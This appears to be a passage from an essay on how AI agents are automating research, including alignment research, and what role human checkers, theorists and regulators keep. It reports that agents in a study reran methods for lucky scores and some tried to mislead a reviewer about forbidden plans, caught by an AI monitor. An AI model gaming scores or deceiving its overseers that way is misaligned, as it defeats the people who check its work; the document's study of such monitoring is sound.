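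Another proposal from Bowkis and colleagues would reduce how much reviewers have to read. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers meant to capture its lessons. The agent would be scored on how well a separate agent could predict the original findings from the new papers alone. This could help human reviewers keep up, but an AI reader might understand papers that people can't follow, so some of the readers in the test should be human.

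Outsiders can also look for flaws in readable arguments. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written by hand. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

All this assumes that people who can follow an account of a system will be better at noticing when the system is wrong. Controlled studies give this only limited support. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants could see the model's formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

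People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as badly overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from how odd the apartment was.

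Explanations help when checking them is much easier than doing the task. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants working on hard mazes were less likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI system if they saw an explanation that was easy to check. On easy mazes, which participants could solve themselves, the explanation made little difference.

Language models raise the risk because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more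 accurate.

These studies concern explanations of single decisions, and their participants were mostly members of the public who spent a few minutes on each answer. A general theory should help more, because specialists can spend years studying it, and once they find its limits, everyone who uses it benefits. They can also test it on cases its author never saw, whereas someone reading an explanation of one answer usually has nothing to compare it with.

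The causes of these failures could still apply to a theory of deep learning. Specialists also trust fluent writing, and a long theory could distract them from a strange input as easily as a formula distracted people from the third bathroom. In the apartment study, the participants who could best predict the model were no better at catching its mistakes. So people may need to make a habit of asking when a theory fails, as well as being able to derive predictions from it.

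It would be fairly inexpensive to test directly whether a readable theory helps people find errors. Researchers could pair a correct theorem about small networks with a false assumption about a real network, and give both to two groups of specialists. One group would get the Lean certificate and the resulting forecasts, and the other would also get a readable account of why the theorem holds. Both groups would have the same budget for training runs. If the second group found the false assumption no more often than the first, the case for human-readable theory would be considerably weaker.

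## What human scientists do during the transition

Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved during the transition, and most breakthroughs to come from people who use AI or work alongside it. They may be right about some parts of research and not others. Research involves choosing a question, proposing ideas, running experiments, checking the results and deciding what to do with them. AI agents already run many of the experiments, and Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026. It is less clear what people still add to the other four tasks.

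### The automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence about proposing ideas comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 Anthropic Fellows Program study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

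Four agents surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score to a shared forum before trying again. Before each run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model.

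Between three and five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives 40%, while closing 80% of one and none of the other gives zero. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that the researchers had held back another benchmark for each failure.

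Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in open-ended audits by another AI system.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers paid the participants $150 an hour, while running an agent's model cost about $4 an hour.

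The comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea once, while the agents saw their scores and could try again, making about 150 attempts per failure. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

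A second comparison is more informative about human ideas. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help either.

But every agent had read the same survey of earlier research. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. If that result is reliable, the agents benefited from published work, much of it by people, even though they gained nothing from a few hours of new advice. New human ideas may help more in deep learning theory, where agents have less to look up.

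Success on small models may also not carry over to the models that companies sell. In an earlier study, Anthropic asked agents to get the best performance from a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the possible improvement in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished on a production model.

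Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

### Choosing what to study

In all these experiments, people defined success before the agents started. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise. Agents can't optimise against a failure that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure, and Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways automation could go wrong. A theorist who wants to predict honesty similarly needs a way to measure it.

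Some scientists already use AI to help choose their research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When looking for a direction, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and OpenAI staff took part in the study, so it doesn't show what scientists in general do.

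One risk is that everyone ends up studying the same things. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found this narrowing in science. The automated researchers also converged. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known paper.

People are not necessarily more original than AI agents. An AI judge rated the human ideas on sycophancy at 36 for novelty, about the same as the agents' winning method at 39. When the researchers made agents discard unoriginal proposals, the winning method scored 64 for novelty but did worse in the audits. For power-seeking, the same procedure produced a much better method. An AI judge may be a poor guide to originality, but these results give little support to the idea that people will keep control of research because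 they have more imagination. A stronger reason for people to choose the research questions is that they need the answers. An overseer might care more about a rare kind of deception than about ten benchmarks on which progress is easy.

### Why checking may become the main job

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who said AI saved them time overall estimated that it saved them just under seven hours a week on average (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026), and they spent most of that time on more research. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions.

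Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and the survey recruited through online panels that may over-represent frequent AI users.

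The share of time spent on checking would grow if AI sped up only the other work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 of them for checking. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other 80 hours shrink to eight and the project takes 28. Checking now accounts for 71% of the time, although it still takes 20 hours. Even if all the other work took no time, the project would be only five times faster than it was originally.

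This should be less of a problem in deep learning theory than in biology, where, as Hall notes, researchers have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Programs can check proofs and numerical predictions, so much of the checking could speed up along with the rest of the research. People would be left mostly with fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a result about small networks applies to a large one. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss errors on such tasks.

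The volume of work is a problem even when each piece is readable. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write its paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. The agents produced 1,601 papers, which would take one person 40 working weeks to read at an hour each.

A monitor running on Opus 4.8 also searched the agents' work for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. A person who read 50 cases at random would have had a 29% chance of seeing no cheating, so people would need AI help to find it. They would then have to check how often the monitor misses something, perhaps by planting cheats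 themselves.

Somebody also has to decide what to do with a result after it has been checked. In the study, scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the best methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Whether a less deceptive model is worth such a loss depends on who will use it and for what. An agent can estimate the loss more precisely, but somebody responsible for the model still has to accept it or look for another method.

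### How long the transition may last

People may not have long to prepare for this role. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

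Partly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The forecast could move back, since an estimate about one company helped move it this far. The transition could also continue after that point, because a company could stop relying on people for research but still have them check it.

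Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

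Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods. Waiting periods postpone capabilities longer because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting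 model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table shows the median delays from both analyses, assuming developers keep the waiting period in place throughout.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

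Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level of ability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would total only 84 days.

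None of these measures comes close to Amodei's extra year or two. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He notes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they could wait without an agreement with China.

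An extra month would hardly matter to theorists who expect to spend a decade on their main problems. It could matter more to people who check AI-written research, because they can't speed up their reading as easily as agents speed up experiments. Extra time also helps with failures that appear only when a model works for days. Chen and colleagues warn that studying these failures requires many long experiments, so automated research could improve alignment more slowly than capabilities.

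The 14-day wait restricts only research on capabilities, so Anthropic could use a new model immediately to study how reward-seeking spreads. A theory of training dynamics is harder to classify, because the same result might make models both more predictable and cheaper to train. The number of people working on safety could matter as much as the timing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

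### Who needs the understanding

AI company staff need the theory first, because they choose a model's data and rewards and can change them before training. They may already have more of it than outsiders do. Simon told Imbue that large laboratories have "massive science of scaling teams", which work out how to adjust each training setting as models grow. If academic theorists gave up, companies would continue this kind of work, but they might keep much of it secret.

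If only companies understood the theory, they would also be left to judge their own work. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race but that the industry should not police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even completely honest researchers at a company could find it hard to recommend a costly delay based on a theory that only they understood.

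Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants governments to have the power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A readable theory would help regulators most in these disputes. Regulators would need people who could ask a company which assumptions its forecast depends on and what measurement would prove it wrong, but they would not have to derive the theory themselves.

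Some of those people should be independent scientists, who can publish criticism that no company or government wants to hear. Imbue gives a broader reason for making theory public. Its chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, says the company funds Simon's research because a scientific theory of deep learning is a great tool for the "democratization of power". Imbue expects better engineering to make deep learning systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolise.

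That is a good argument against leaving the theory in a few companies' hands, but public theory may do less to spread power than Imbue hopes. Anyone can read the paper on µP, the method for tuning a large model on a small one, but only a rich organisation can afford the large model. If theory did make powerful systems much easier to build, overseers would have more developers to watch. Outsiders would be able to question companies' claims and to build similar systems, but only the first clearly helps oversight. Simon told Imbue that he was never quite sure how much regulation should motivate his research.

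Even outsiders who understand AI can do little to oversee it without access to developers' internal information. A scientist who wants to forecast how reward-seeking will spread needs samples of a model's attempts, which are stored on the developer's computers. METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only because the company let it see internal data and talk to staff. Amodei proposes requiring every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily.

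Someone with understanding and access may still lack authority. The formula for wall stress protected people from boiler explosions only where owners had to obey the inspector. An embedded evaluator who saw reward-seeking grow tenfold during a training run could explain the danger to the developer and recommend repairing the graders. But the run could continue anyway unless the developer had agreed to follow such advice or a regulator could compel it to.
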